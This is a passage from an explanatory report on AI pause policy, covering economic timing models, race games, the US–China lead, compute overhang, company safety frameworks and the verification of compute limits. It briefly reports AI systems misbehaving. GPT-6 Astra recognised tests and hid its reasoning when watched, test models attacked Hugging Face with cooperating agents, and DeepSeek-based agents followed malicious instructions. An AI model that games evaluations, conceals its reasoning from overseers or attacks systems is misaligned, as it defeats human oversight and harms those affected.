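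That result also requires knowledge from early models to remain useful for later ones. If half of that knowledge doesn't carry over, the pause's benefit falls from 60 percentage points to 44. In experiments on emergent misalignment, a repair that Li and colleagues derived from one misaligned model made another model's misalignment worse. Those models differed in their training data rather than their capability, so this is only weak evidence that knowledge would be lost between generations.

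A pause of fixed length may be too short. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5% a month, close to what the AI Futures Project proposed for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final model in Gan's scenario would have a hazard 57 times this limit, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. With every computer working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. If research is half as productive, it takes more than 34 months. Gan allows only 30 months before a rival could overtake the developer, so in that case no policy could keep the hazard below the limit and also preserve the developer's lead.

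### What people lose by waiting

Gan measures the downside of safety work by how much value customers lose from AI services. If safety research is as productive as in his example, the plan he finds that loses the least value while staying within the limit begins with 7.5 months of safety research alone. Under this plan, customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years, but 4.1% over five. The five-year loss is small because he assumes that customers get the full service as soon as the dangerous period ends.

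People would lose less at first under a pause that covers only the training of new models, since they could keep using existing ones. Firms have not yet made full use of those models. In Demirer and colleagues' study, for instance, human review held back software releases even as programmers wrote far more code. Such firms might not gain much from better models until they reorganise.

The largest losses from a pause could come from delaying systems much more capable than today's. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later.

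*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) turns this point into a formal argument against long delays. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to make AI risk a serious subject, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and who may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but only for a limited time.

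His simplest model asks whether launching superintelligence now would raise the life expectancy of people alive today. Without it, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

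(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

### When waiting is worth the deaths

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people continue to die at the normal rate. The launch date that gives the longest life expectancy is

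t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is today.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, so that r is 0.105. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch, but average life expectancy would rise from 700 years to about 910. If the risk fell by 50% a year, the wait would be 3.9 years, because research would remove most of the risk quickly. If it fell by 1% a year, people should launch at once, because too many would die waiting for a small improvement.

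By this formula, people should launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), however high it was at the start. With 10% progress a year, that threshold is 18.6%. Someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people alive today would accept that chance of everyone dying, because waiting another year would then lose more expected life than it saved.

With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress a year, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait at 9.4 years. That rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It falls to 6.7 years if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, then rises to 8.4 if each extra year of life is also worth a little less to someone who already has many.

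### A short pause near the end

Bostrom doubts that safety research would progress at a constant rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research, so he expects a burst of progress that soon fades. In one scenario, the system arrives after five years, and the risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that.

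If the risk is 50% today, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends, and lowers the risk at launch to about 20%. If people could also choose how quickly to reach the system, the best plan would skip the five years of development and pause for the same 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be higher, at about 26%, but the launch would come much sooner. Bostrom sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conflicts with Amodei's proposal to slow down before models reach critical levels of capability.

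Gan's results mostly favour pausing early. He found a substantial benefit from pausing later only when stronger models tripled the productivity of safety research and half of the earlier knowledge was lost. In that case, the best pause began at month 9.2 of 18, but it reduced the risk by only three percentage points more than an immediate pause.

Bostrom and Gan disagree partly about what happens while people wait. In most of Bostrom's models the danger comes at launch, so a finished system that nobody has launched is harmless, whereas in Gan's model a capable system is dangerous as long as it is running. The attack on Hugging Face supports Gan's assumption, because it came from models that OpenAI was only testing. Bostrom does consider a world in which death rates double once such systems exist, and the best pauses then become shorter or stay the same.

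Bostrom also replaces the fixed launch date with a series of safety tests, so that people launch early if the system passes and wait if it fails. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. He assumes that a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 30% of its tests. A system that recognised the tests might fail far fewer, and people would then launch too soon.

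### Objections to Bostrom's models

Some readers have objected that the 97% threshold would also justify killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy would be the same as with a 97% chance of everyone dying, and Bostrom allows that the probability of catastrophe could be read as the fraction of people who die. Almost everyone would find killing 97% of people horrifying, yet a 97% chance of extinction seems even worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

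Bostrom replied that the threshold shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop. His reply answers the objection to the 97% figure, but the objection also applies, less strongly, to his later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under his timing formula is when the risk is still 32%.

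A more basic objection is that these models leave out future generations. Bostrom did this deliberately and left the question of what would be best if they counted for later work. He notes that his 2003 research found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

In the model, the best length of wait depends heavily on what people value. Suppose they care only about whether humanity survives, and each year of waiting carries an invented 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress a year, the best wait rises from 9 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to less than 1%. Both calculations use the same assumptions about AI, but the first treats ordinary deaths during the wait as the main harm of waiting, and the second leaves them out.

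In the basic formula, every year of safety progress shortens the remaining wait by exactly a year, so redoing the calculation each year for the people then alive would not delay the launch forever. But Bostrom accepts that real decision-makers might keep putting it off, for instance if those in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting.

His models may also underestimate other medical progress. If ordinary research brought death rates down to the level he expects from superintelligence, people would lose much less by waiting. In the scenario with the system five years away and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would then be 6.3 years instead of 1.3.

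### Why the models disagree

Other economists have studied the same trade-off under different assumptions. Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The planner knows the risk, and waiting does not reduce it, so the question is how much danger the extra wealth is worth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly additional wealth adds less to people's satisfaction as they get richer. If AI also helps people live longer, the planner accepts much more risk.

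More cautiously, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner may refuse to develop transformative AI at all if nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero. They say this conclusion can change only if there is no upper limit to how much better life can get, because then a large enough gain could outweigh the chance of extinction.

To use invented numbers, if life today is worth 80 and such a limit caps the best possible life at 100, no amount of wealth can justify more than a 20% risk of extinction. At that risk, the expected value of even the best life falls to 80. Without a limit, someone could justify almost any risk by imagining a good enough future. Even then, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer.

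Discounting has a similar effect. Bostrom's threshold of 97% depends on benefits that people would receive over many centuries. If they count each future year as worth 3% less than the one before, the threshold falls to about 44%. But a higher discount rate can favour an earlier launch if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

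In their 2024 paper on regulating transformative technologies, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society doesn't know a technology's harms in advance and learns about them while deciding how fast to adopt it. Koh and Sanguanmoo classify this as learning by waiting, because the information arrives with time and not with wider use. Under that assumption, delay gives society time to learn about the harms, a benefit it cannot have in Jones's model, where the risk is already known. If people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it, however, slower adoption would also slow that learning.

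Whether it is safe to learn about a technology by using it depends on whether people can stop using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can scale a technology back, which fits some decisions about AI much better than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off if users discover a serious fault. If the company publishes the model's weights, other people can keep running it whatever anyone learns later. The case for waiting is therefore stronger before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model as an online service, even if people understand it equally poorly in both cases.

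## Rivals, growing hardware and the risk of backfire

Even if waiting makes AI safer, a country that waits alone may lose its lead to one that does not. Critics of a pause often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether the description fits depends on how much the countries fear losing control of AI compared with how much they want to win.

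### The race as a two-player game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the winner's system is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and its system is safe if it still wins. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose C.

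Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − s)/σ))

Here s is the chance that a racing state's system is safe (0.85), and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ at 0.1, the racing state wins 82% of the time. The table uses these formulas, with W at 1, to show what one state can expect.

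| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 4, each state does best by copying the other. Both would prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone. When C is 10, pausing is slightly better even against a rival that races, because the state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning, and winning would prevent the catastrophe. The game shifts from the first case to the second at a C of about 1.6, and from the second to the third at about 8.9.

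Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. With W at 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. The model assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which favors pausing, whereas in Gan's model the benefit depends on how productive safety research is. Even if a pause left a 5% risk, though, the lower threshold would rise only to about 2.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result with a simpler game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, a country that races while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the payoff for coming first, B is the payoff for coming second, and x is the slower country's chance of coming first. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so mutual restraint is stable when the shared harm from a reckless race is more than 2. Racing is still the best response to a racing rival, because in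 this model both countries suffer that harm as soon as either one races.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe deters neither side from deploying AI. He compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy, assuming the timing and risk are the same either way. Since a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, its harm cancels out of the comparison. He starts from a situation in which somebody is about to deploy, so his conclusion has little bearing on an agreement made earlier.

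Tan's model is more worrying when each side thinks its own system is safer, because fear of catastrophe then becomes a reason to hurry. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and a developer thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%. Going first is then worth an extra 10 to that developer. Both rivals can reason this way, though at least one must be wrong. Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei and Musk, but Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

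Restraint can make sense even if disaster is unlikely. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, considers a game in which nobody builds superintelligence during a joint pause. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the chance must exceed 50%. One reader objected that leaders who hope superintelligence will save them from ageing may value winning very highly.

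### Shared beliefs and detection

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states agree on C, which makes a joint pause look easier than it may be. Suppose the United States puts C at 4 and China puts it at 1. China then races regardless of what the United States does. The United States does best to race too, because 4 is below the threshold of 8.9 for pausing alone. The less worried state therefore determines the outcome, so persuading only one government achieves little.

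The researchers argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. These show growing concern but do not measure C. Trump also revoked the order in January 2025. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

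A clear lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause and its rival less so. If the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning an equal contest, it prefers to pause even if its rival races, once C exceeds about 1.4. The rival joins the pause only if C exceeds about 3.6. Between these values, the front-runner pauses and the rival races, which raises the rival's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 15% to about 6%, because the careful front-runner usually wins.

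Roussel and colleagues leave detection out of their model, but their payoffs show why detection matters. If C is 2 and the states are equally capable, a government should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will too. If C is 4, it needs to be only 31% confident. Reliable monitoring is therefore most valuable when governments are only moderately afraid. If C is below 1.6, monitoring alone cannot make a joint pause stable, because each side would want to cheat even if it knew the other was complying.

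Their model also has only one round, so a state cannot punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues extend their own game to many rounds and find that the threat of renewed racing can sustain restraint. The threat works better if advanced AI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, and it works only if countries discover cheating in time to respond. Near the end of a race, a government might detect a violation too late to do so.

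### How large the leads are

The United States would lose some of its lead over China if it paused alone. Epoch AI estimates the lead by comparing the dates at which American and Chinese models reached similar scores on its Capabilities Index. Since 2023, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The UK's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through their developers. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

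The lead may have grown again since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate that put the lead over open-weight models at three to six months, and suggests that it could widen to nine months. American officials have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. American developers have also strengthened their defences against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

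Other estimates put the American lead at about 3%, though a small percentage can represent months of progress. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% in October. The best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a seven-month lead is worth about 8 points, or 5% of a score of 160.

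Even the lag in months depends on how researchers measure it. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. At a rate of 14 points a year, that gap would be about seven months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have identical scores. Researchers will get different answers if they match the weaker model with the next leading model above it, match it with the next one below it, or compare trend lines.

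American laboratories are often closer to each other. Relative to a trend line through Epoch's scores since April 2024, OpenAI has ranged from 1.6 months ahead to 5.7 months behind, Google DeepMind from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind, and xAI from 1 month behind to 11.5 months behind. A laboratory that paused alone for a few months could easily lose first place. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance before selling shares to the public, which gives both a strong reason not to fall behind.

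These estimates mostly compare released models, and METR has found better unreleased models inside the companies, so the true leads could be larger or smaller. A month's pause also might not shorten the lead by a full month. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, as many American observers believe, they would slow down once they had no better American models to copy. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

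### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is hardware that accumulates during a pause and could allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the hardware available for the largest training run doubles and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result. A developer's effective compute would then quadruple each year.

Without a pause, developers could train a model with four times today's effective compute after one year, and study it before training one with 16 times after two. If they stopped training larger models for two years while hardware and algorithms kept improving, their next model could go straight to 16 times today's effective compute. It would arrive no sooner than without the pause, but nobody would have learned from a model with four times the compute first.

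A jump this large requires companies to keep buying chips they cannot yet use for larger training runs. They might well, because customers would still pay to use existing models. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms through small experiments, although it would be hard to confirm that the improvements work at the prohibited scale. The jump also requires regulators to lift the limit suddenly. It would be smaller if the pause discouraged investment or slowed research.

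In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project, where he works, modelled the effect of delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continued. The median forecast was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. The figure comes from a model, not an observed pause, but it suggests that stopping one large run achieves little if the rest of the laboratory keeps working.

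A broader halt would leave developers less to catch up on when it ended. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training, but let people keep using current AI. The research limits would slow improvements in algorithms. Stopping hardware from accumulating too would require limits on the production or sale of advanced chips.

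Regulators could also let development restart gradually. If they doubled the permitted effective compute every six months, developers would need two years to reach 16 times the old level, and could test a model at each stage. But the unused hardware would still exist, so a company or country that broke the rules could advance much further than it could have before the pause. A gradual restart therefore depends more on enforcement as the overhang grows.

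Safety gains during the pause could outweigh the danger of a larger jump. Gan's estimate does not show whether they would, because he assumes development after a pause continues exactly as it would have before. Overhang is a strong argument against a long pause that limits only the size of training runs. It is a much weaker argument against a pause that also covers chips and research.

### Other ways a pause could backfire

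Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher then at the non-profit EleutherAI, gave overhang as one of several arguments against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She also expected a pause to move AI work to countries and companies that took less care. That concern is reasonable, since agents built on a DeepSeek model readily followed malicious instructions in US government tests.

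How much work would move elsewhere depends on who has to pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who answer every proposal for a joint pause by objecting that America cannot stop alone. A joint pause would still leave out some countries, but they would need large numbers of advanced chips to take over frontier work. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI postponed releases after losing access to some chips, which suggests that even an established developer cannot easily replace them.

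Belrose also argued that alignment researchers need feedback from real, advanced systems, and she expected them to fall back on theory without new models. Amodei's view of the 2023 models supports her, but a pause on training today would leave researchers with models much more informative than those. Her objection would become stronger again if the pause lasted long enough for researchers to learn all they could from today's models.

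Belrose also worried that enforcing a worldwide pause could require oppressive state power. Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and large data centres are hard to hide. But better algorithms would let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips, so inspectors might eventually have to monitor many more people, a problem that a short pause mostly avoids.

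Companies could gain power too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company would benefit from rules that froze everyone in their current positions, but it would lose its advantage under a common ceiling because rivals could catch up while it waited. An independent regulator would answer Karpf's objection better than trusting the leader to be fair.

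Continuing the race could also concentrate power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) note that people often justify racing on the grounds that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If it would, they argue, the race itself increases the risk of great-power war and loss of control, and undermines liberal democracy.

### Amodei and Lifland on pausing first

Amodei rejected a pause on 30 November 2026 because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He instead proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

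Lifland replied the next day that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it is serious. It should then, he said, try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), his group's longer-term aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040.

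The two men disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. No American lead is nearly that long, so Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. If Amodei is right, a slowdown no longer than the lead could achieve much more.

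However, Amodei's speed limit may not provide even the extra year. Lifland's group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day period were used throughout the transition, the group estimates delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain. Amodei would also let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially.

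Amodei has also not clearly said whether he would support a pause that included China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to answer this, because a joint pause would remove the concern about authoritarian states building advanced AI first. Amodei's other two reasons would still apply, but Mowshowitz finds little argument in Amodei's essay that developers can build superintelligence safely.

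Lifland's plan has a different weakness, which is that a visible American pause could reassure Chinese leaders who already fear losing control of AI but would not persuade leaders who care mainly about winning. The United States could limit its risk by setting a deadline. Even if China did not slow down, a three-month pause would use up less than half of an average seven-month lead, but it would use up most of the lead if that were really only four months.

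Amodei wants to talk to China while keeping restrictions on its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The restrictions protect the American lead and give negotiators something to offer, but they also make an agreement look like an attempt to hold China back. alesziegler, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that China would accept being permanently second and thinks an equal ceiling on both countries is more likely. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, China's state-run *Global Times* accused Amodei, over his September essay, of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance.

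The American government's objection is almost the reverse. Alberto quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and NDTV reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, saw China's progress as proof that the United States must not slow development through excessive regulation. In the race game's terms, both men put W close to 1. If they also consider the harm from losing control small, racing is their best choice, and a better offer from China would not change that.

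There is still some room for talks. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the two governments have agreed to set up for reporting AI incidents. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged them to discuss both loss of control and the pace of development, without expecting a quick treaty. Such talks could show each government how seriously the other takes the danger.

American officials could also decide how large a lead they need before slowing down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington this question and none had a clear answer. She suspects the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better". If so, even a much larger lead would not make the United States willing to slow down.

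## How a pause would be triggered, checked and ended

Companies or countries that agree to a pause need a rule for when it starts, a definition of what has to stop, a way to detect cheating and a plan for ending it. The 2023 letter addressed the first two by setting GPT-4 as the ceiling. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but did not explain how they would do so. Later proposals are much more detailed, but several parts of them depend on things that nobody yet knows how to measure.

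### Compute limits and danger thresholds

A government can forbid training runs above a fixed amount of compute, or it can adopt a conditional pause, which begins only if tests reveal a dangerous ability. An inspector can estimate a run's compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run, but no one can test a model until it exists.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses compute as the trigger for a "Compute Pause Button". One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. The paper argues that tests cannot detect dangers nobody has thought to test for. The attack on Hugging Face, which depended on agents cooperating, supports this argument.

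Compute is much easier to measure than danger, but a fixed compute limit soon allows more capable models than it did when regulators set it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in two years' time would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

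Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. The panel would track efficiency with broad tests of what models can do. If a new model needed only a third of the compute to match an older one, the panel might cut the limit to a third. This is a good use of tests because the panel would not have to spot a particular danger. But the panel would have to choose the right tests, and the researchers concede that it would need a large safety margin because testing is still imprecise.

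### What companies have promised

Companies' plans for pausing mostly rely on danger thresholds. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared these with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They say that in a good framework, a company sets a required level of protection for each danger threshold and commits to pause if a model reaches the threshold before that protection is in place.

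An assessment of each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The scores cover whole frameworks, including matters such as audits, and measure what companies wrote, not what they would do in an emergency.

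Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing a halt, and that it was unclear who would make the decision or could veto it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe", which a company and its critics could interpret differently. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but a commitment only to consider halting is hard to violate.

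Holden Karnofsky defends this sort of vagueness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compares the early commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases to find and fix its faults. Polished rules might take decades of research. He would judge companies less on rigour than on how often they revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the open questions.

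This is a reasonable way to begin, but revisions can also weaken a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It then changed that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had said the year before that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

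Each exception makes some sense, because a careful company that stops may only let a careless one take the lead. But the leading American laboratories are often within a few months of each other, so Anthropic's condition for pausing may rarely be met. And if every company adopts OpenAI's exception, the least careful developer can release all the others from their promises.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

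A conditional pause also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Counting an unclear result as a pass can let through a model that recognises tests, but counting it as a failure may mean developers have to stop quite often, at least until testing improves.

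Scher and colleagues argue for a low, fixed limit that takes effect early, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A government that waits for one may act too late. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, inspectors have to control who runs it as well as who trains its successor, which would require much more intrusive checks.

The main limit they propose is 10^24 FLOP per training run. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so developers could not repeat the training runs for some models the public already uses. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a run at the limit would match DeepSeek-R1 in about 15 months, and a limit set just above today's models would soon allow much better ones. This is a reason for a limit that otherwise looks excessive,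 since neither model has caused a catastrophe.

Their argument shows that a limit needs a safety margin, but not how wide the margin should be. The ignorance that makes 10^25 risky also means no one can show that 10^24 is safe, or that a limit ten times higher would be unsafe. The choice of margin depends on whether someone worries more about a catastrophe or about giving up useful models unnecessarily.

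The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, worries more about unnecessary restrictions than the treaty's drafters do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to define in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks, and to slow companies down only after they pass that point. Companies would then have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. The researchers are not certain that even this would do more good than harm, but they want the government to start building the means of verification now, because otherwise it could not carry out their plan when companies reached the threshold.

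### What an international halt would cover

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement that would begin with the United States and China. Both countries would sit on an executive council and press others to join. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Developers could keep making specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

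The agreement would also ban research aimed at more capable general models, which is its most controversial part. The researchers call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but think the compute limit would fail without them. The transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like it could undermine the agreement with little warning.

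Even steady progress in algorithms would make the agreement harder to enforce. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored building than that of 16 H100s, advanced Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to cut that limit to a single chip within about two and a half years to maintain the same protection. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the researchers consider both difficult and wrong.

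The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They prefer a long agreement that leaders can end early to a short one they would have to renew. They also reject the hope that AI could solve alignment during a brief pause, since people would first need to be able to trust the AI doing the work.

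### Checking chips and researchers

Inspectors have a good chance of verifying the compute limit, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and looking for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Tracking only new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

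By a rough calculation, 16 hidden H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach 10^24. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve half that speed. Lower-precision arithmetic could halve both times. A small group could therefore carry out a run that should have been monitored, but one that the agreement forbids would take years.

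Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to check whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. At first, they would need constant physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later do much of the checking, but they do not trust remote checks on chips whose location is unknown.

Research is harder to check than hardware because nobody can inspect an idea, and someone could test a new algorithm in a training run too small to need approval. By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. The ban would probably stop open work at large companies, but a small secret group could be very hard to find.

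Al Ramiah and colleagues focus more on making forbidden runs technically impossible. A chip might count its own operations and stop at a ceiling, need a licence to keep working, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. They compare this with an employer who deducts tax before paying wages, which prevents evasion instead of punishing it later. They would combine these chip features with a register of chips, checks on buyers and export controls, and they think a pause could collapse unless all of these are in place. They admit the hardware is not ready. They also took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, so their proposal is not independent support for his.

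A group of more than two dozen researchers suggested a simpler hardware rule in October 2026. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They want manufacturers to stop, for perhaps ten years, making chips that can train frontier models, and to make chips that can run existing models efficiently but not train new ones. Inspectors would then have less to watch each year, because no new training chips would appear. But the training chips already in data centres could still train models, so somebody would have to deal with them first.

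### Punishing violations

Verification reveals cheating but does not stop a country that cheats openly. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy, sanctions and limits on chip sales. If these failed, members could use other means to disrupt the offending project. The researchers do not specify these means but compare them with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

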